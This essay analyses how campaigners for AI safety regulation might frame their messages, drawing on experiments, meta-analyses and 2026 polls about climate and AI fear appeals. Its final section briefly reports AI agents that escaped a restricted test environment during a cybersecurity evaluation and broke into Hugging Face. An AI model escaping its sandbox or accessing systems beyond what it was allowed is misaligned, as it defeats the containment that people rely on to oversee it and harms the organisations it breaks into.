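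Intentions rose most when people imagined themselves in a bad but still preventable future caused by climate change. This also made them more afraid and angry, and raised their sense of risk. Imagining a fictional character in the same future raised intentions less, and imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not detectably raise them.

Another strategy worked best for getting people to share climate headlines. People who wrote brief comments on why the headlines mattered to people they knew were 16% more willing to share them than people who did no exercise. Their intentions to act did not fall, so campaigners may not need to frighten anyone to spread their message.

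Some results complicate the advice to explain why an action works. Telling people how much various actions would cut emissions raised their estimates of the actions' impact but not their intentions to act. The disaster exercise raised intentions but not estimates of impact. One possible reason is that Sinclair and colleagues asked how much an action would help if many people took it. A person can think that a million letters would sway the Senate and still not write one because she doubts that enough other people will write.

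The American results may overstate how well fear works, because the researchers measured intentions rather than behaviour. They gave participants links to real petitions, but a programming error lost some records of who clicked. They also excluded people who denied climate change or its human causes, and the sample leaned liberal, so the trial included few of the kind of people whose support the alarming text had reduced elsewhere.

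The two trials therefore do not contradict each other, but they cannot show why fear helped in one and not in the other. The American exercise stressed that the disaster was preventable, which should matter according to the extended parallel process model. It also had a more sympathetic audience and involved a less demanding request. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both messages to the same people and counting how many then took a demanding action.

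### Matching the message to the request

The AI campaigner should choose the action she wants before she chooses a tone. If she wants a post to be shared widely, alarm will probably help, though she risks losing some of the doubtful people it reaches. If she wants voters to tell a pollster that they support the testing law, the climate trials support using examples of public pressure that led to a working safety rule.

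Letters to a senator are harder to get, and little in these trials reliably produced effort. When the 63-country data are split by politics, the only message that increased tree planting was the statement that 99% of climate scientists agree, and it worked only among liberals. She could not honestly make a similar claim, because AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. But she can learn from how participants spent their time. A reader with ten free minutes who spends eight on a harrowing account of extinction has two left for the letter, so the leaflet should be short and the letter easy to send.

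She should also distrust her own guess about which version will work. In a linked study that Vlasceanu and colleagues describe, neither academics nor members of the public could predict how the messages would affect tree planting among Americans. Simple rules, such as assuming no message would have any effect, were at least as accurate.

### Whether anxious people do more

A campaigner might also look at whether people who already have climate anxiety do more for the climate. Climate anxiety is fear and worry about climate change, whether or not it impairs daily life. If anxious people do more, a warning that makes people anxious could seem justified despite the distress it causes.

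On average, people with more eco-anxiety report more pro-environmental action. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 34,206 participants, gives an average correlation of r = 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. This means anxiety scores account for about 6% of the differences in how much action people report. The link was stronger for public action such as activism (0.36) than for private action such as saving energy (0.22). But results varied so much across studies that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61.

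A larger 2025 meta-analysis by Kühner and colleagues covered 94 studies and about 170,000 people in 27 countries. According to Eco-Business' *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, the analysis linked climate anxiety to both greater climate action and lower wellbeing. Almost three-quarters of the studies came from the Global North, according to idw's *Study* (2025), so the pattern may differ in the poorer countries that climate change is likely to hit hardest.

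Anxiety might encourage action in one way and discourage it in another. Innocenti, Santarelli and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?*, looked for both effects among 394 Italian adults. They measured how far thoughts of climate change disturbed participants' concentration and sleep, how often participants acted to protect the environment, and how confident they were that they could handle difficulties in life (general self-efficacy).

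Among people with equal self-efficacy, each extra point of anxiety went with 1.49 more points on the action scale. But each point of anxiety also went with 0.324 points less self-efficacy, and each point of self-efficacy went with 0.53 points more action. Multiplying the last two figures gives the indirect link:

−0.324 × 0.53 ≈ −0.17

The two links add up to about +1.32. More anxious people in this sample reported more action overall, and lower self-efficacy offset only about a ninth of the direct link. The study gives little support to "eco-paralysis", the idea that anxiety stops people acting. The researchers had no scale for paralysis and inferred it from the small negative link. They also recruited through social spaces at the University of Florence and asked participants to pass the survey on, so the sample may not represent Italians in general.

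In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) used a broader British sample of 2,087 people surveyed in 2022 and 2023. They asked how likely people were, over the next year, to support disruptive but non-violent protests, join community projects, or persuade friends and relatives to cut their emissions. On a five-point scale, people with mild climate anxiety scored 0.63 points higher than people with none, and those with high anxiety scored 1.23 points higher. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and concern about climate change.

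### Why the correlations cannot show that anxiety causes action

Someone who cares a lot about climate change may lose sleep over it and also join a protest, even if the lost sleep didn't lead her to protest. If concern correlates at 0.5 with both anxiety and action, and anxiety has no effect on action, then anxiety and action will still correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost exactly the average in the 2026 meta-analysis.

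Adjusting for concern helps, but Wolstenholme and colleagues measured it with only four questions. Two people can give the same four answers and still differ in how much they care, and the one who cares more may be both more anxious and more active. Adjustment also cannot remove the influence of things the survey left out, such as having activist friends.

Taking action may also cause anxiety. A student who joins a climate group because her flatmate did may spend a year reading about floods and watching votes fail, and become more frightened as a result. Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?* lists climate scientists, journalists and teachers, who regularly encounter information about climate change, among those more prone to climate anxiety. Activism may calm other people. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite research in which people who took collective action were less anxious. If action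 reduces anxiety, any motivating effect of anxiety would be harder to detect.

Following the same people over time can show whether anxiety comes before action. The 2026 meta-analysis cites a study by Pavani and colleagues in which anxiety predicted later behaviour with a coefficient of 0.15. This modest association is consistent with a small causal effect, but growing concern could still cause first the anxiety and then the behaviour.

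Some of the link between climate anxiety and action may come from how questionnaires measure anxiety. One widely used scale includes items about behaviour, such as trying to do less that contributes to climate change, alongside items about nightmares and poor concentration. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, Küplen, Somogyi and colleagues (2026) analysed the behaviour items separately, using data from 435 students at Colorado State University. In their main analysis, only those items predicted how many kinds of climate action students had taken. A score that combines all the items could therefore suggest that anxious students act more, partly because students who say they try to act also say they have acted.

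This problem does not account for the Italian and British results, because both teams used only items about distress and disruption. The student data do not show that distress is irrelevant either, because Küplen and colleagues entered all parts of the scale into the analysis at once. If distress leads people to act by first making them want to, holding that motivation constant would hide its effect. In a second analysis with a different statistical model, emotional distress had a small positive link with action.

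Experiments are better evidence about cause because they randomly assign people to read the frightening text. The 63-country trial suggests that making people feel worse about climate change can increase sharing while reducing effort. But the trial doesn't isolate the effect of anxiety, because an alarming article also informs readers and takes up their time. A few minutes of unpleasant reading may also affect people quite differently from months of worry.

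### Whether moderate anxiety is best

A popular compromise is that moderate anxiety leads to the most action. On this view, people with no anxiety have no reason to act and people with too much are paralysed, so a graph of action against anxiety would look like an upside-down U. Innocenti and colleagues quote an earlier paper's suggestion that "a moderate level of anxiety could engender feelings of virtue" and so prompt people to rethink harmful habits. The idea is intuitive, since someone too distressed to leave the house will not go out canvassing.

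The British survey does not show the downturn. People with mild anxiety scored 0.63 higher on activism than people with none, and people with high anxiety scored another 0.60 higher. For intentions to change one's own habits, such as diet and travel, the differences were 0.35 and 0.40. But Wolstenholme and colleagues counted anxiety as high when a person's average answer was above "rarely", so their top group mixed people who sometimes lost sleep with people who almost always did. They also asked about intentions, and a severely anxious person may intend to do more than she can manage.

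Other studies give mixed answers. The 2026 meta-analysis cites some evidence of a curved relationship between anxiety and action, and one study in which the link weakened at high levels of anxiety. It also cites studies that found a straight-line relationship. Even where the link weakens, highly anxious people may still do more than moderately anxious ones. The meta-analysis could not test for a curve because that requires each participant's scores rather than each study's average.

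Severe anxiety may reduce action, but nobody has shown at what level of anxiety action peaks, or that most worried people are near that level. To test this well, researchers would need to recruit enough severely anxious people, follow them for months and record what they do. They would also have to show that action falls beyond the peak, rather than just levels off.

Even if it were well established that action peaks at a certain level of anxiety, campaigners would find this hard to use because they can't control how anxious their readers already are. If such a peak exists, a warning that moves an indifferent reader towards it could push an already frightened one past it.

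## Deciding whether to name extinction: effects on support for AI regulation

The climate trials are only weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning about AI, because their participants had been hearing about floods and heatwaves for years, while extinction by AI is still unfamiliar to many voters. Researchers have begun to test warnings about AI directly, but most have asked readers how dangerous AI seems, and few have asked whether they would support a law regulating it.

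### Fear, hope and support for a regulator

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI is advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

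Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. The fear article cut the share of participants choosing 1 to a third of the control group's, and raised the share choosing 7 from 2% to 9%.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

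Roniger's analysis suggests why the most frightening article did not win the most support. Readers were more likely to want regulation if they were frightened, found their article credible, or thought regulation would be effective. The last of these is consistent with the fear-appeal findings on response efficacy. Readers found the fear article the least credible. Suppose it gained five points of support by frightening people but lost two because some of them didn't believe it. A hopeful article that gained one point through fear and two through confidence in the regulator would have the same net gain of three points.

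The results were different when Roniger asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, where the fear article raised support most. Readers who felt more fear tended to support a pause more, and those who felt more hope tended to support it less. Perhaps readers who have just learned about progress on safety see less need for a pause. If so, people campaigning for a pause have more reason to use fear than people campaigning for a testing law do.

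These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between groups, because Roniger assigned people to articles but could not assign them to feel afraid or to trust a regulator. Someone who already wanted regulation might have found any warning more credible. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may have affected the results. With about 300 people in each group, she would have missed a true difference of d = 0.15 about half the time. She advised caution because she had tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

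All three articles described a possible catastrophe, so the dissertation gives some evidence that warning people about catastrophic AI raises support for regulation, but it doesn't show whether using the word "extinction" raises support further.

### How far headlines and a lecture move beliefs

Larger experiments confirm that extinction messages change what people believe about the danger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

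The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect may come from reading any news about AI.

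The experiments could have filled the biggest gap in this research. In the first, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. In the second, they added questions about AI governance and policies. But their article reports none of these results. It covers only beliefs about what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter. The data are in a public archive, so another researcher could run the comparison.

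Hearing a full argument in person may change people's views more than reading a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

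About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 answered the surveys both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster if companies went largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges and the reported medians are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept the same range.

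Newcomers moved most, as the table shows. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

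The newcomers were at least as worried as the rest at the start, so their larger shift was not simply due to having more room to move. Among the experts, 20% is only two people, too few to show that the talk made experts less worried.

The share of the audience who strongly agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% before the talk to 85% after it. The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of being asked the same question twice in one evening. The audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. Some people may have wanted to please the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The survey also did not ask about any law.

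Two less rigorous studies suggest even larger effects, but their methods make the results less useful. Noah Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said their concern had increased, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But the study had no control group, 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives, and he asked people how the text had changed them, which many people will answer by reporting some change out of politeness. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

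*Paper Summary* describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch adults saw news items about AI and extinction. On average, 40% of participants rated AI extinction as more likely afterwards. The researchers counted any rise in a participant's estimate as a success and anything else, even a fall, as no effect. If people answered carelessly both times, a sizeable share of estimates would rise by chance, so campaigners can learn very little from the 40% figure.

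### Support that does not depend on fear of extinction

Many people want AI regulation without believing that AI could kill everyone. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of Americans supported the standards without being concerned about survival, which is about half of those who were not concerned.

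For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions moment by moment, then discussed the messages. In the first round, they supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies tested included government safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. Focus groups are small and have no randomly assigned comparison group, but this result matches the poll.

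Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't guarantee support for regulating it. Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk from AI than other people but were less willing to regulate it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a September 2026 *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development. Among Donald Trump's voters, 60% saw that much risk and 44% wanted a pause, compared with 70% and 58% of Kamala Harris's voters.

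In deciding whether to support regulation, people also seem to consider whether existing rules are adequate and whether they trust whoever would enforce new ones. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk from AI or trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that views on whether EU regulation was appropriate were among the best predictors of support for legal requirements. People who were more interested in AI tended to know more about the rules, but their interest did not lead directly to wanting more of them.

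Neither survey can show what would happen if a message changed these beliefs, but they do suggest that an extinction warning leaves some of them unaddressed. A voter may assume that the government already tests dangerous AI systems, or that it would test them badly. A woman in one of Engagious's liberal groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation". A sentence saying who would run the tests, and what would happen to a company that failed one, addresses both groups' concerns.

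### Disbelief and backlash

None of the AI experiments described here found that warnings made readers less willing, on average, to support a law. In Roniger's study, even the article that readers found least credible increased support for regulation compared with the control group.

Evidence of disbelief is easier to find. In its first round of groups, Engagious told participants to take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the *Politico* poll that Landymore described, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Campaigners who quote a chief executive may therefore lose some readers who would have accepted the same point from someone with no financial interest in AI.

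People who reject a warning about extinction may still accept that AI is risky. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined comments from people who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and cautioned that these people might be responding to its specifics. A reader who thinks AI is dangerous, but less dangerous than nuclear weapons, could reasonably disagree with the statement and still vote for safety tests.

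An average could also hide a loss of support among sceptics, like the one that followed the alarming climate text, if extinction messages gained support among other people. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but their published results do not separate conservatives from liberals. Ruling out such a loss would require reporting policy support separately for sceptics.

### Signatures, and what remains months later

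Participants in the AI studies answered questions within minutes of the message, and most of the answers required no sacrifice, so the studies provide little evidence about whether people would sustain the effort needed to pass a law.

Research on other political subjects suggests that a message's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people talked to an AI system that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or democratic reform. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points and support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, but the two effects were uncorrelated. If warnings about AI work in a similar way, the leaflet that most increases support for regulation may not be the one that prompts the most people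 to act.

Persuasion also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that all the effects of persuasive conversations on 2,782 people's attitudes had shrunk substantially five to ten months later. In a separate study, conversations with an AI system or a professional canvasser persuaded people to give to charity, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effects of a leaflet are unlikely to last longer than those of a whole conversation.

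Public awareness has nevertheless kept growing. In each of its surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory asks about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% named AI or something similar, such as robots. The figure rose to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025, and 34% in the latest survey, reported in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

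Sampling error alone would rarely produce a jump from 24% to 34%. But the observatory calls its method rough, and it recruits through an online panel whose members may follow technology news more closely than most people. It tentatively attributes the rise to recent advances in AI and a summer of incidents and press coverage. Possibly, the effect of a single message fades, while repeated news keeps people thinking about the subject. The surveys cannot test this, because each one samples different people and does not record what they had read.

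The fading mainly affects when a campaign should send its message. A message that raises support for a few weeks could still help if it arrives just before a vote. If it is sent a year early, it would probably need repeating, and anyone it distresses would be distressed again.

People new to the subject are also becoming rarer. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, before the wave of warnings from AI company staff in September 2026. In a Harvard audience, people who already knew the arguments well raised their estimates a quarter as much as people who knew only a little. If voters in general respond like that audience, naming extinction will change fewer minds now than it did in 2024.

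### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Critics also object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. The 2023 *Nature* editorial made this argument, and some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether extinction headlines distract people from present harms. If they do, people who read the headlines should worry less about those harms than people who read nothing. The table gives the differences between the two groups. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

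| Belief about AI's present harms | Experiment and scale | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
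| They would have a large impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would have a large impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the critics predicted. It fell just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about more harms. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the third experiment's result, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a fall of 0.42 points is unlikely. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

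The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the finding "rather definitive" and says people should have expected it, because explaining one way AI is frightening does not usually make its other dangers seem less frightening, and may make them seem more so. The first experiment fits this view, since the extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms.

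However, the finding is definitive only about what the public worries about just after reading headlines. Many critics are more concerned about governments. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that governance suffers when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need rules. Voters can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a legislative committee can hold hearings on both. If the committee has time for six hearings on AI and spends five on superintelligence, biased hiring software gets at most one, however much voters care about it.

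An experiment on headlines cannot settle that dispute. Researchers would need to compare hearings, bills and enforcement budgets before and after waves of extinction warnings, and account for everything else that changed. In September 2026, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*, a news agency story in the Otago Daily Times, reported a push for legislation after Anthropic researchers warned of extinction. Whether such rules displace protection against present harms depends on their content. A law requiring companies to test their systems and report serious incidents could reveal biased decisions as well as dangerous abilities, but a treaty that only limited the training of the largest models would not help someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program.

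### When naming extinction is worth it

The campaigner for the testing law probably doesn't need the word "extinction" on her leaflet. Most voters already support safety standards, including many who do not fear extinction, and nobody has shown that the word adds support for such a law. She could also lose some credibility with readers who think the claim is far-fetched or self-serving. She would do better to use the space to explain what the tests check, who runs them and why the present rules fall short.

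Someone campaigning for a pause has a stronger case for naming extinction. A pause would cost a great deal, fewer people want one, and in Roniger's experiment fear raised support for a pause more than for other policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so campaigners need to give voters a reason for anything more drastic, and their main one is the possibility of extinction. They should give the source of any probability they quote, preferably a scientist with no stake in the AI companies.

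Naming extinction may also be right when it doesn't increase support for regulation. If a voter or senator asks a campaigner why she cares about AI, she should answer truthfully, even if a milder answer would poll better. She can leave extinction off a leaflet without deceiving anyone. But if she denies that it worries her and someone later finds her old posts about it, she will confirm the suspicion that people who talk about AI risk hide their motives.

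## Choosing a subject: extinction, jobs, children or a real incident

A campaigner who is open about her fear of extinction still has to choose a subject for her leaflet. Most voters already tell pollsters that they want rules for AI, but far fewer rank AI among the problems they care about most. The leaflet therefore has to make voters care more about AI as well as win their agreement, and the most frightening subject may not be the best one for that.

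### Belief without priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that *The Argument*, a political magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both.

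If 2% of voters held both views and 6% prioritised AI, then about a third of those who prioritised AI thought extinction likely. That is not much higher than the 27% among all voters, although rounding makes the one-third figure imprecise. Most people who prioritise AI seem to have other reasons for doing so. Convincing more voters that extinction is likely might therefore do little to make them prioritise AI, though one poll cannot show what would happen if a message changed their minds.

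The claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A woman who is behind on her rent and waiting for an operation will probably name the cost of living and health care, and if the question allows only two answers, she can't name a third worry.

Pollsters get very different figures for AI depending on how many issues people may choose. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest and second biggest issues from a list of 16. In an October poll of 1,119 adults, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, let people count several issues as most important to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported what registered voters in the same poll wanted from Congress.

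| Poll in 2026 | What people chose | AI | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, June | The biggest issue facing the country | 1% | 29% |
| Puck, June | The biggest or second biggest issue | 4% | 46% |
| EconoTimes, October | Issues among the most important for their vote | 35% | 85% |
| Sanders and Catalini, October | High priorities for the next Congress | about 40% | about 80% |

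Some of the difference between June and October may be a real rise, because AI incidents over the summer and warnings from company staff in September came in between, but the questions differ too much to tell. AI trailed household costs by a wide margin in both months. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July to name, in their own words, the one issue they wanted candidates to discuss, fewer than 4% named AI. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters on election day in November called the economy the top issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

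Low salience matters because politicians notice it. In Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% expected inflation to be among voters' three most important issues and 6% expected AI or data centres to be. A senator's aide who expects the same has little reason to put an AI testing law ahead of a housing bill. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and lobbyists largely decide what happens to it.

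Polls that ask only about support look much better for campaigners. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June. Given a choice between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation, 78% preferred the standards and 8% preferred no regulation. Voters also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. The question named extreme risks, including AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human control, but voters were not asked how much those risks mattered compared with other problems.

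Polls from groups that promote a policy should be read with caution. Jain (2026), in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, complains that interest groups often word questions to get the answer they want and leave out unwelcome results. Even fair wording can greatly affect the results. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

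Still, the broad support for regulation is probably real. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults held that view, as did 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations.

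### Ranking 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, a team whose lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, wanted to know which subjects would get Americans to act. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Over two days in October 2025, they asked 1,063 people which messages would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

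The researchers used a best-worst choice test, which market researchers call MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times. The method prevents people from giving every message a top score, which they often do on rating scales.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last in every group.

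A best-worst test ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure the effect of each one. Suppose two voters, Ana and Ben, see the four invented messages below. The middle columns give the true change, in percentage points, that each message would make to each voter's chance of writing to a senator. The score is +1 for a best pick, −1 for a worst pick and 0 otherwise.

| Invented message | Effect on Ana | Effect on Ben | Both choose it as | Score |
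|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | +9 | +1 | best | +1 |
| AI chatbots can harm children | +8 | 0 | neither | 0 |
| AI could help terrorists build a weapon | +7 | −1 | neither | 0 |
| AI could cause human extinction | +6 | −4 | worst | −1 |

The extinction message would make Ana more likely to write and Ben less likely, but both give it the same score. Every best pick comes with a worst pick, so the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are, and some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages work well. Researchers need a comparison group that reads no message to find out whether an extinction message helps, does nothing or does harm. The randomised experiments on AI warnings that included such a group did not find that warnings reduced average support for regulation.

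The test also relies on people knowing what would move them. In the climate research, people were poor at predicting which messages would work.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can noticeably lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored about zero without its message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, but that message did badly enough to pull the theme's score down. A better-written extinction message might also have changed that theme's position. The three messages about children scored more consistently, so poor wording is less of a risk there.

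Jobs may be less useful to a campaigner than their first place suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about work but rarely connected their own risk of unemployment with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Only 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, though that is up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). A threat to children seems easier to turn into a demand for a law, since parents don't expect a child to make a chatbot safe.

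### Whether reminders of death make people defensive

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic. They engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They also become defensive when reminded that they will die.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people cope with knowing that they will die by believing in a culture that will outlast them and feeling that they are valued members of it. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that culture. In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about their own death or about watching television, then judge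 the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. The students who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the other students did.

In 2010 the psychologists Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of 0.35, equivalent to a standardised difference of about 0.75. Averages of this kind are inflated because researchers are less likely to publish small studies that find no effect.

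Larger and more careful replications have mostly failed. Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated the 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the original researchers had advised on and others designed their own, but neither approach reproduced the effect. Two preregistered experiments by Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also found no effect.

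Pyszczynski and two co-authors replied that Many Labs 4 had included laboratories with fewer participants than the plan required, and that the effect appeared in the larger laboratories that had followed expert advice. That analysis is still disputed. Even if they are right, an effect that specialists can produce only under particular conditions is a poor basis for predicting how a voter will respond to a leaflet.

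Even if the effect were reliable, the paper's conclusion would not follow directly from the theory. The 1994 experiment measured how people defended their country, and a voter whose outlook includes distrust of technology companies might defend that outlook by turning against those companies. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring from research on other topics and have no direct experimental evidence about AI messages.

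Their own ranking also doesn't fit the idea well. Weapons of mass destruction should remind readers of death about as strongly as extinction does, but messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did better still, although focus group participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. The main meta-analysis of fear appeals gives the idea only modest support, because messages that mentioned death may have been less persuasive immediately afterwards but still persuaded people.

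The low ranking of extinction messages has simpler explanations than terror management theory. People may think extinction unlikely, doubt that a petition would prevent it, or find it hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues make a good case for the last explanation using *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. Its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War, whereas an AI takeover has no such precedent.

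### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 campaigners gained a smaller but real example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious had just tested a script that asked people to take catastrophic risk seriously because the heads of AI companies did. That argument had failed with conservatives, and for the second round of focus groups, in August, the firm replaced it with a plain account of the break-in.

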